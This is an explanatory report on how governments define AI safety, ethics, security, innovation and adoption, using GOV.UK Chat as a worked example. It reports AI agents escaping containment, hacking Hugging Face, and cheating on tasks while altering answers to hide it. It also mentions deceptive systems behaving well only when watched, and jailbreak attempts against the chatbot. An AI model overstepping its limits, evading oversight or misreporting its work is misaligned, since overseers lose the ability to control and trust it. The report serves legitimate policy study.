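# What governments mean by AI safety, AI ethics, AI security, AI innovation and AI adoption

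## The five terms and the parts of government that use them

Governments use five terms to describe most of their work on artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, though people disagree about which harms count. AI ethics means making AI respect rights and values such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. AI security means protecting against hostile actors. AI innovation covers new AI products, firms and research, and in policy papers the term often also signals a preference for light regulation. AI adoption is the spread of existing tools into government, business and daily life.

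No one is responsible for keeping these meanings distinct. Each term belongs to a policy community, meaning officials, regulators and outside experts who share training, problems and vocabulary, but the communities freely borrow one another's terms. *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele) found no consistent definition of "AI safety" in either research or regulation. The communities' different concerns are easiest to see when they all consider the same machine.

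### Five questions about one chatbot

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services in ordinary language. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit behind the government's website, launched it in the government's phone app in May 2026. Benefits, tax and driving were among the most popular subjects in the first weeks, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes how the chatbot works in *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published in October 2025. The software searches about 100,000 pages of government guidance for passages close in meaning to the user's question. A large language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, at the time) writes an answer from those passages, and a model then checks the answer's tone and quality and whether any of it amounts to advice. The user sees the answer with links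 to the original pages. The chatbot does not make decisions about anyone's claim. In an example from the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), a new parent who asks what help is available gets one answer that combines guidance from the tax authority, the education department and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits.

If a benefits office starts sending claimants to GOV.UK Chat, a safety official first asks how it fails. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the service raised the chatbot's accuracy score from 76% to 90%. Its assessors fail any answer that falls short of the standards for published guidance, so many of the remaining 10% are incomplete rather than wrong, but incomplete answers can still do harm. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on tax for people who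 cannot afford an adviser, asked the chatbot about the charge on winter fuel payments. The group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes an answer that treated a person's pension as their only income, although the charge depends on total taxable income above £35,000. The answer went on to tell the user to check, but someone who read only the first line could have been misled.

The safety official also asks whether the system can escape human control. This is of little concern for now, because the chatbot only produces text. It will become more of a concern if GDS continues its experiments with agentic AI, software that carries out tasks for the user. *AI safety*, a briefing for the British Parliament (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents running on an OpenAI model got out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they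 had done.

An ethics official asks whom the chatbot serves badly. One member of the public asked GDS what it offered people without a smartphone, since the chatbot existed only in the app. GDS replied that the website remained open to everyone and that it planned to explore a web version. The official would also want accuracy scores for separate groups, such as claimants who write English as a second language, as well as an overall average. Privacy is another concern. The software rejects any question containing something that looks like a phone number, email address or card number, and GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months. Fairness can also count in the chatbot's favour. The launch notice, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, presents it as help for retirees facing a complicated set of entitlements, and those who give up on claiming are presumably often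 the ones who most need the money.

Security officials worry about people who try to break the system. During its pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and its safeguards stopped all of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also attacked the system. Its testers found it resilient overall but would not promise that every future attempt would fail, which testing cannot guarantee.

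The same official also has to think about attackers who use AI. In late November 2026 a cyber-attack took DWP's online benefits services offline. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, says Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that AI had enabled the attack, and cited its speed and nature. There is little public evidence for this claim. Burnham did not explain what the AI had done, and his office used softer wording, as ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out. An attack of this kind counts as an AI security problem even if nobody has found a fault in a chatbot.

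An innovation official would ask whether the government's arrangement with its supplier helps firms build new products or mainly gives one American company a reference customer. GDS bought the technology through what the official record calls an "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", and Anthropic's engineers advised on the design. A reader of the GDS blog asked why the government had not built and hosted its own model from open ones. The product manager, Sam Dub, answered that the team had tested open-source models and chosen on accuracy and speed. That is a sensible reason for someone running a service, though a trade official hoping for a domestic industry might have weighed the options differently.

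The adoption official wants to know whether people use the chatbot and whether it saves time. About 7,800 people tried it in its first seven weeks, before any publicity. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by then, so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. GDS also reports that 73% of surveyed app users found it useful, but that figure is probably based on 45 responses, the number GDS lists for its app study, so it is weak evidence. The larger goal is fewer phone calls, and Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the tool as part of a wider plan to reduce demand on government helplines. *Conversational Platform*, the record for the telephone assistant run by DWP, the benefits department, lists similar aims, including more self-service for callers and better protection of "the public purse".

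These officials' aims can conflict even when they agree on the facts. Answers take 10.7 seconds on average, and users in tests were happier with faster ones. GDS could show each answer as the model writes it, but some of the safeguards would then need to be redesigned. Some users also wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal details, which the privacy filter is meant to keep out.

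### Who asks which question

Particular public bodies tend to use particular terms, though the match is loose. The pattern in Britain changed in July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT and reassigned its functions. The right-hand column follows the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) for the bodies it covers.

| Term | Bodies that mostly use it | British examples after July 2026 |
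| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Science ministries and testing institutes | AISI, now in the Cabinet Office |
| AI ethics | Equality, privacy and human-rights bodies | The Office for Equality and Opportunity, now in the local government ministry; the data-protection regulator |
| AI security | Cyber, defence and intelligence agencies | The National Cyber Security Centre |
| AI innovation | Trade and industry departments | The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
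| AI adoption | Digital-service and procurement units | The Cabinet Office, for the civil service; GDS, now in the culture department |

One department often has to use several of these vocabularies. DSIT used to house AISI, GDS and innovation policy, so its ministers were responsible for testing AI, spreading its use and growing the industry. The Cabinet Office has inherited a smaller mix of these responsibilities and now oversees both AISI and the push to get civil servants using AI. In the United States, the federal testing body, CAISI (the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025), is part of the Commerce Department, which mainly deals with American industry.

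It is unclear whether splitting up AI policy helps. The government argues that technology is not a separate sector and that each department should own its part. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, worries that the change may spread AI policy so thinly that nobody can grasp it, and doubts how much of it the AI minister would oversee day to day. Responsibility for adoption alone is now split among several bodies, including the Cabinet Office and GDS. Ball also lists "AI adoption and preparedness" under the business department, presumably meaning adoption by firms.

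"Security" also has more than one meaning. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scheme for scoring American AI policies, has one category for "national security", which covers adversaries who use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare or military advantage, and another for "safety and security", which covers protecting the public from harm caused by AI deployment. Both categories include cybersecurity.

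Researchers are also split between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. In their account, safety researchers attribute failures to badly specified objectives and look for better control over the system, whereas ethics researchers trace them to institutions that encode old inequities and ask whose interests the system serves.

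Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model classify 3,555 papers, and it put 95.4% of them under "disengagement" from the other field. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field, and many technical papers have no reason to, so the high figure does not necessarily indicate hostility. They also hold that the divide shapes which risks governments prioritize. This is plausible, given where governments find their advisers, but a count of papers cannot establish it.

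### Accident, misuse and wider social effects

A second way to sort the subject is by the source of the harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a misleading answer about winter fuel payments. Misuse is harm that someone causes by using AI for a hostile or criminal purpose. For some years analysts mostly used these two categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that they were incomplete and added a third, "structure". Their examples included nuclear deterrence, where AI could make a stand-off less stable even if no system failed and nobody misused one.

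In government documents the third category has become broader and more domestic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026), part of a series that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain, divides risks into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms to society from widespread deployment. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* illustrates the three categories with misleading information, cyberattacks and disruption to the labour market. "Wider social effects" is the plainest name for the third. In the benefits office, an example would be a helpline that shrinks because most people now use the chatbot, so that those who cannot use it wait longer.

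The boundaries are not always clear. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival), one commenter read the post as placing negligence between accident and misuse, because a negligent developer means no harm but takes a risk that a careful person would refuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right for policy purposes, because "accident" describes what people intended, and whether someone should be held responsible is a separate question.

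Bias is harder to classify. If a diagnostic tool works less well for minority ethnic patients, that bias is an accident by the definition above, because nobody intends it. Many ethics researchers would object that "accident" makes a predictable result of unequal data sound like bad luck.

Each of these categories falls under more than one term. Security officials deal mostly with misuse, and ethics officials with a mixture of accidents and social effects. Safety officials may consider one category or all of them their responsibility, depending on whose definition of safety they use.

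### Where a definition can live

When two officials disagree about what "AI safety" means, it helps to ask where each got the definition. Definitions usually come from one of four sources, which differ in whom they bind.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a statutory definition determines both what a law covers and what an agency has the authority to enforce. If the law leaves a word undefined, courts in many countries use its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by it. But a precise definition can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, and officials had to change it six times within a decade.

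A mandate is the written statement of what a public body must and must not do, and it binds the body's staff. AISI's main task is to test new models before and after release. Ministers can rewrite a mandate if it isn't set by statute.

Strategy documents and speeches contain working definitions, which can be broad because they bind hardly anyone. The British government, for example, defined AI safety in an introduction to the 2023 summit as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Strategies show priorities more clearly than duties. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national AI strategies, found that every country in its sample presented AI as a means of development. Nigeria, for instance, ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy. The study also found that attention to safety was uneven and mostly about near-term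 risks.

The last place the terms appear is in the names of government bodies. A name doesn't define the term it uses, but most outsiders never read past it. Of the five terms, the AI Security Institute has only "security" in its name, but its stated goal on its website is advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

The four can differ at the same time. According to Rough, "AI safety" in Britain covers everything from biased training data to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability. The new power to make AI safety regulations, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposes to consider loss of control, a classic safety concern, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so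 a safety problem may get its legal basis from a security law.

### A short chronology

AI safety and AI ethics developed as research fields from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and by about 2019 ethics principles such as fairness and transparency were the main topic of policy discussion.

In 2023 the most prominent term was "safety". President Biden's executive order that October applied it to harms ranging from intellectual property violations to nuclear threats, and Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November.

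The British and American governments put more emphasis on security and innovation in February 2025. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety regulation. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for "ethical" AI, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

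The term "safety" reappeared alongside "security" in 2026, after that summer's incidents with AI agents. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

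## AI safety: from preventing accidents to preventing every harm

In 2016 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues wrote a technical agenda for AI safety. It dealt with accidents, or "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits it with setting the field's early direction. In 2023 the British government used "AI safety" to cover harm of any type, to anyone, intended or not. By then the term had spread well beyond specialists. Brigitte Nerlich (2024) searched a news database and found that English-language coverage took off shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

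Four meanings of "AI safety" matter most to governments. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, mostly mean keeping advanced AI under human control. Testing institutes mean checking the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Ministers have often meant preventing every kind of harm. Engineers of aircraft, power plants and weapons mean dependable performance in a known setting. Many people switch between these meanings, and the differences become hard to ignore only when they have to agree on what would prove a system safe.

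### Keeping control of advanced AI

Alignment researchers worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct, which at worst could lead to human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this focus the "Catastrophic Conception" of AI safety and think it is as old as the term "AI safety". One of their examples is Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and wrote that humanity might become only Earth's "second most powerful" species.

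The argument usually begins with the claim that as AI systems become more capable, they will act more independently and pursue longer-term goals without supervision. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well will tend to accumulate them. If its goals differ even somewhat from what people want, it may compete with people for resources, and a capable enough system could win.

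Nobody can collect statistics on human extinction, so researchers in this tradition accept evidence that an aviation regulator would probably consider weak. They rely on theoretical arguments and on experiments in which a system trained by rewards learns to pursue the wrong goal. They are less reassured than others by good behaviour in tests, because a deceptive system might behave well only while people are watching. This is one reason they are interested in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

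Since the summer of 2026, people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have also had real incidents to cite. That September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had altered their answers to hide the cheating. These incidents are good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of an agent, but much weaker evidence that the loss would be permanent, as the argument for extinction risk requires.

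The main remedy is more research on alignment and on supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In one proposed method, called debate, a model defends its answer against another system, often a copy of itself, and a person judges whether the defence holds up. Researchers hope this will work even when the person could not check the answer directly. They can test such methods on questions that the model answers better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, who then checks whether the method worked. The other remedy is to slow down AI development, which governments and major developers have discussed, according to Rough.

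### Testing the most capable models

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave its new testing body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. For such an institute, a dangerous ability is a problem even if nobody has used it, so a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon fails the test. In its statement on safety testing at the 2023 summit, the government wanted tests to cover harmful abilities in areas such as national security and public safety, along with abilities that might cause significant harm to society.

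The accepted evidence of a model's safety is how it behaves in tests, where testers set it tasks or pose as attackers. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because someone more persistent may get dangerous instructions out of a model even when the testers could not. After a bad result, the developer normally adds safeguards and the testers try again. In Britain this presumably depends a good deal on the developer's cooperation, since the government has not relied on legislation.

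The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is close to this usage. Over 100 independent experts guided it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and its secretariat sits within the UK institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The 2026 report covers only the most capable general-purpose AI and the "emerging risks" at the frontier of its abilities, so its three categories of risk don't extend to other types of system. A simple credit-scoring program would fall outside the report's scope, however unfair its decisions, because it performs only one task.

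The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. Its answer is to combine several imperfect methods, including threat modelling (working out how harm could come about), tests of dangerous abilities and incident reporting.

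### Preventing all harm

The broadest official definition of AI safety comes from the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting at Bletchley Park. The document acknowledges that the term has no universally agreed definition and proposes "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These include physical, psychological and economic harms "caused to individuals, groups, organisations, nations or globally".

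The summit had a much narrower agenda. It concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber-attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as risks but left them to other international bodies and to domestic policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had urged the government to aim for a broad definition, and the government's written definition was broad. Quoting it as evidence of what Britain was working on in 2023 would overstate the range of the work.

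Something similar happened in the United States. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which appeared in the Federal Register on 1 November, had the title "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It contained 33 lettered definitions, none of them of "AI safety". The section on safety and security covered:

- guidelines for developing AI and for red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws by acting as adversaries
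- reports to the government from companies building the most powerful models
- checks on foreign customers who rent American computing power
- risks to critical infrastructure, and the use of AI in cyber defence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- the labelling and detection of AI-generated content
- models that anyone can download and modify
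- security reviews of federal data before release
- a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI

The reporting duty applied to models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception. Until officials wrote a better technical test, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

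Biden's executive order on AI covered safety in one section and workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy in others, but it did not fully separate safety from fairness. Its definition of red-teaming included the search for discriminatory outputs. Its section on consumers and patients ordered the health department to set up an "AI safety program" to record clinical errors and other incidents that harmed patients, "including through bias or discrimination".

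That programme illustrates how the all-harms meaning works in practice. It treats any harm to a patient as a failure, whether the cause was a software fault or unrepresentative data. The evidence consists of incident reports collected from hospitals, and the remedy is guidance on avoiding the same harm elsewhere. Other harms would need different evidence and remedies. To show that a hiring tool is unfair, for example, an investigator would compare outcomes across groups, and the remedy might be a discrimination claim. The broad definition doesn't include a standard of proof, so investigators have to use the standard of whichever field deals with the harm.

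President Trump revoked the order, along with others, on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's online copy of US law (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one.

### Dependable performance in a known setting

Engineers had agreed on what safety meant long before these arguments began. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite an international standards guide that defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the relevant harms are mainly damage to health, property and the environment.

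An engineer can call a system safe only for a stated purpose in stated conditions, so aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power, recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear energy. He considered this comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought experts should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

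Engineers then work backwards from the agreed figure. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, limits how often a protective function may fail when needed. The limit is one time in ten at the lowest level and about one in 10,000 at the highest. The main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by data, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. If the argument does not hold up, the designers must reduce the risk or restrict the use, or the regulator withholds approval.

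An engineer could not place GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy score on this scale until somebody had decided which wrong answers are hazardous and how many of those a benefits claimant should have to tolerate.

### The case for separate names

The best-known objection to the broad meaning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about human extinction from AI for more than a decade. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he argues that "having AIs not kill everyone" and making banks' AI systems lend fairly should have separate names, because people should think about different problems differently.

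These two problems differ in ways that matter for policy. A bank can compare its loan decisions across groups, find a bias, correct it and check again the following year. If Yudkowsky is right about extinction, no one will survive to correct the mistake, so a method that depends on learning from mistakes will not work. Most of the people who know how to audit loan decisions also do not know how to contain a capable agent.

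Others objected on political grounds. One person who attended a March 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that the broad meaning mixed contested subjects, such as content moderation, with subjects on which the parties agreed, such as bioweapons. This could lead conservatives to regard all AI safety as "woke AI". When Trump revoked Biden's order, its bioweapons provisions ended along with its civil-rights provisions, which offers some support for this worry. But Trump revoked many other orders that day, and he might have revoked this one whatever it contained.

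Albergotti also points out that the American agency responsible for workplace safety deals with physical harm, and that nobody expects it to prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. This supports having separate agencies more than it supports having separate terms, because Biden's order used "safe" very broadly and still assigned biological weapons to the Department of Homeland Security and tenant screening to the housing department.

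Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers on bias were broadening the term to stop work on extinction, though he called this a guess and gave no evidence. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", disagreed that the broad definition was new. She told Albergotti that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used it, and that the British institute had tried to narrow it.

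### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli treat the dispute as a change in language. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand over time. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" to mean intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The meaning later expanded "horizontally" to new situations, such as offices and the internet, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, including single or unintended acts.

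Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition and find both kinds of creep in AI. Vertical creep has added milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot, to the physical injuries and severe psychological damage that safety engineers have traditionally considered. Horizontal creep has added systemic injustice, including biased hiring and damage to democracy. It has also added existential risk, Yudkowsky's subject, which is as much an addition to the engineers' definition as fair lending is.

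Fearnley and Habli see both drawbacks and benefits in this expansion, and decline to say whether it is good or bad overall. A field that has to prevent every harm can become overloaded and vague. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Loose usage also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. But the expansion should also make safety cases clearer, because developers who can no longer assume that "safe" means "will not injure anyone" have to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them.

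Fearnley and Habli's evidence shows convincingly that people now use "safety" for more things than engineers did. It is less clear that any one group gradually broadened its own usage. Alignment researchers did not start with aircraft safety and then extend the term to human extinction, and Nelson's trust and safety teams had a different history again. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this when they note that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. "Collision" may be a better word than "creep", at least for the horizontal kind, because several groups with different meanings ended up in the same policy discussions after 2022. Each could sincerely accuse the others of changing what the word meant.

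### The complaint from safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means adopting engineers' vocabulary while dropping the requirements behind it. They argue that the public may end up bearing more risk as a result.

Khlaaf and Myers West's clearest example is the safety case. In engineering, a public decision first sets how much risk is tolerable, and a safety case then argues that a system stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's framework for its most capable models instead uses a safety case to help set the limit, so the developer decides both how much risk is acceptable and whether its product meets the standard. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined a catastrophe or given a probability. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity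 it means a staged attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds, while AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

They worry most about the armed forces. An official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that a system meets established military standards when it has only "a veneer of safety". They point to a US Defense Department task force on generative AI, which could have started from those standards but evaluated models' general capabilities instead. They think a high score on general tasks gives a commander little evidence that the model can identify a target reliably.

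Much of this is persuasive. The developers' terms do differ from the engineers', and general tests are a poor substitute for tests in the intended setting. The claim about consequences has less support. Khlaaf and Myers West describe militaries using poorly tested AI, including Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, but do not show that the vocabulary of AI safety led anyone to approve those systems. They also portray AI safety advocates as people who want to speed up military adoption. Some may, but this poorly describes those who want development to slow down.

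Events in 2026 also made it harder to defend their 2025 view that loss of control was speculative and distracted from established hazards. The OpenAI agents that later hacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal evaluation, before anyone had chosen a setting for their use. An assessment that begins only when a customer has a specific purpose would have come too late. A safety engineer might reply that a test laboratory is also a setting, with hazards that somebody should have analysed. That seems fair, but it means accepting an agent's own behaviour as one of the hazards.

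### The case for one shared word

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that several groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it is. The White House's Blueprint and a California bill, SB 1047, both dealt with safe AI. The Blueprint covered discrimination and other unintended harm in ordinary use, while the bill, which the governor vetoed, covered mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. In Wang's view, a shared term lets such groups work together, and several of them jointly shaped Biden's order.

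Sharing the term "AI safety" also lets people challenge whoever sets the agenda. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" If "AI safety" had officially meant only preventing extinction, the organisers could have answered that her example was outside the summit's scope.

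Wang recognises that this kind of cooperation has a drawback. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips largely because of its rivalry with China. People worried about extinction could support the same policy as a safety measure, but less attention then went to the possibility that the rivalry itself makes catastrophe more likely. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) doubts that broad discussions often bring groups together. He thinks participants at the international summits raised valid concerns that rarely connected, and risked confusing one another's categories of risk.

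Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning. They argue that a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's existing projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. A definition based on extinction leaves out bias and privacy, while one based on engineering methods leaves out philosophical work on alignment and proposals to license large models. In their view, only the aim of preventing harm covers everything that people recognise as AI safety, and it lets governments judge each project by how much harm it might prevent.

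The definition excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to improve political representation. These exclusions answer the charge that the concept is so broad that it means nothing. But the definition doesn't help an official with a fixed budget compare a small chance of catastrophe with a certain but limited injustice.

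The remaining argument is that safety depends on the social setting in which people use a system. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made this argument in a 2023 *Science* article, which Fearnley and Habli quote. Lazar and Nelson wrote that unchecked digital technologies end up serving people who seek money and influence, and undermining rights, justice and democratic government. They concluded that making AI safe includes "mitigating risks to those values, too".

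Khlaaf and Myers West agree with part of this argument, that nobody can judge a model's safety apart from its use. One of their main complaints about developers' tests is that they try to do so. But the importance of context doesn't determine which harms to count. An engineer can study how nurses use a diagnostic tool, including the pressure they work under, and still record only injuries to patients. Lazar and Nelson also need the premise that safety work should prevent damage to rights and democracy. People who reject the broad meaning of safety usually reject that premise, though many would accept the point about context.

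### What legislators read now

The House of Commons Library, which prepares briefings for members of Parliament, published its introduction to AI safety on 12 October 2026. In it, Rough first describes AI safety loosely as "ways of mitigating potential risks", then gives the 2023 wording, which covers all harms, as the government's interpretation. Rough explains this wording to mean that systems benefit people and are "aligned with human values", which is the language of alignment researchers. The definition is therefore still in use, even though the Conservative government that wrote it has left office and the institute founded in 2023 now has "security" in its name.

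Rough tells members that AI safety is an "emerging concept" and that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Technical approaches aim for reliable, secure systems that behave as instructed. Other approaches emphasise the setting, Rough says, linking to Lazar and Nelson's article. Rough adds that "some approaches" focus on catastrophe, with a link to Harding and Kirk-Giannini. The government responded to the summer's incidents, Rough reports, by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability", which *Computer Weekly* compared to first responders for cyber-attacks.

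Rough's briefing therefore gives legislators most of the competing meanings without choosing between them. It covers the engineers' meaning least. The summary mentions reliability, but there is nothing about how much risk is tolerable or who should decide, the questions Starr would have started with.

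## AI ethics: fairness, rights and trustworthy AI

Researchers in AI ethics usually start with a system already in use and ask whom it harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to studies like these. Researchers in this tradition hold that harm comes from the way people build and use a system as well as from the model. They therefore look for evidence in audits, deployed systems and the experience of the people affected. They also want those people to have a say in the design and a way to challenge decisions.

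Governments took up AI ethics in the form of lists of principles. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023) cites a 2019 count by Anna Jobin and colleagues that had already found 84 such documents, some of them from private bodies. Many countries based their own lists on two published in spring 2019, one from the OECD and one from the EU.

### The OECD and EU principles

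The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five principles. AI should contribute to inclusive growth and well-being. The people who develop and run it should respect the law, human rights and democracy, including by treating people fairly and protecting their privacy. AI systems should be transparent and explainable, they should be robust, secure and safe, and someone should be accountable for them. The second principle, on rights and values, covers most of what ethics researchers work on, including non-discrimination, dignity, social justice and labour rights. The Recommendation defines "AI system" and "stakeholders" but not fairness.

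OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and the other members expect it to do its best to follow it. The lack of legal force probably made agreement easier. The following month, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

The principles had 47 adherents, including the EU, when ministers revised them in May 2024 (OECD, 2024). The new text gives more space to misinformation and mentions environmental sustainability. It also recommends having ways to override, repair or retire a system that behaves dangerously, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by safety. The OECD thus includes safety in its list of ethical principles, while Britain's 2023 definition of safety covers harms such as bias.

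The OECD also had commercial reasons for wanting ethical AI, and these overlap with the aims of AI adoption policy. The preamble describes trustworthiness as a key condition for the spread of AI, and the OECD hoped to turn it into a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

The EU's list came from 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed. More than 500 comments arrived on their first draft, and in April 2019 they published the final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). They call AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and they set seven requirements:

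- human control, with people able to oversee what a system does
- reliable performance, resistance to attack and a fallback plan
- respect for privacy and sound handling of data
- openness about how a system works and about the fact that it is AI
- freedom from unfair bias, and access for people with disabilities
- benefit to society and the environment, including future generations
- accountability, including redress for people whom a system harms

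In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a practical checklist that developers and users of AI can fill in themselves. If a company ticks every box, the only evidence that it meets the requirements is its own assessment.

### Ethical, responsible, trustworthy and rights-respecting

Official documents use these four adjectives almost interchangeably, but they commit people to different things.

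| Term | What it usually describes | What someone who uses it has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical AI | A system in line with moral values | Very little, unless they name the values and a way to check them |
| Responsible AI | The conduct of the people who build and use a system | Follow a process, such as an impact assessment, if an employer or a law requires one |
| Trustworthy AI | In the EU guidelines, a system that is lawful, ethical and robust | Obey the law in any case; meet the other requirements only by choice |
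| Rights-respecting AI | A system that does not infringe people's existing rights | Meet legal duties that courts and regulators can enforce |

Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, thinks "ethical AI" is appealing partly because it is vague, so people can use the term without having to define it. "Responsible AI" is somewhat more specific because it draws attention to what people do. For example, a Canadian directive on automated decisions makes a senior official in each programme responsible for meeting its requirements.

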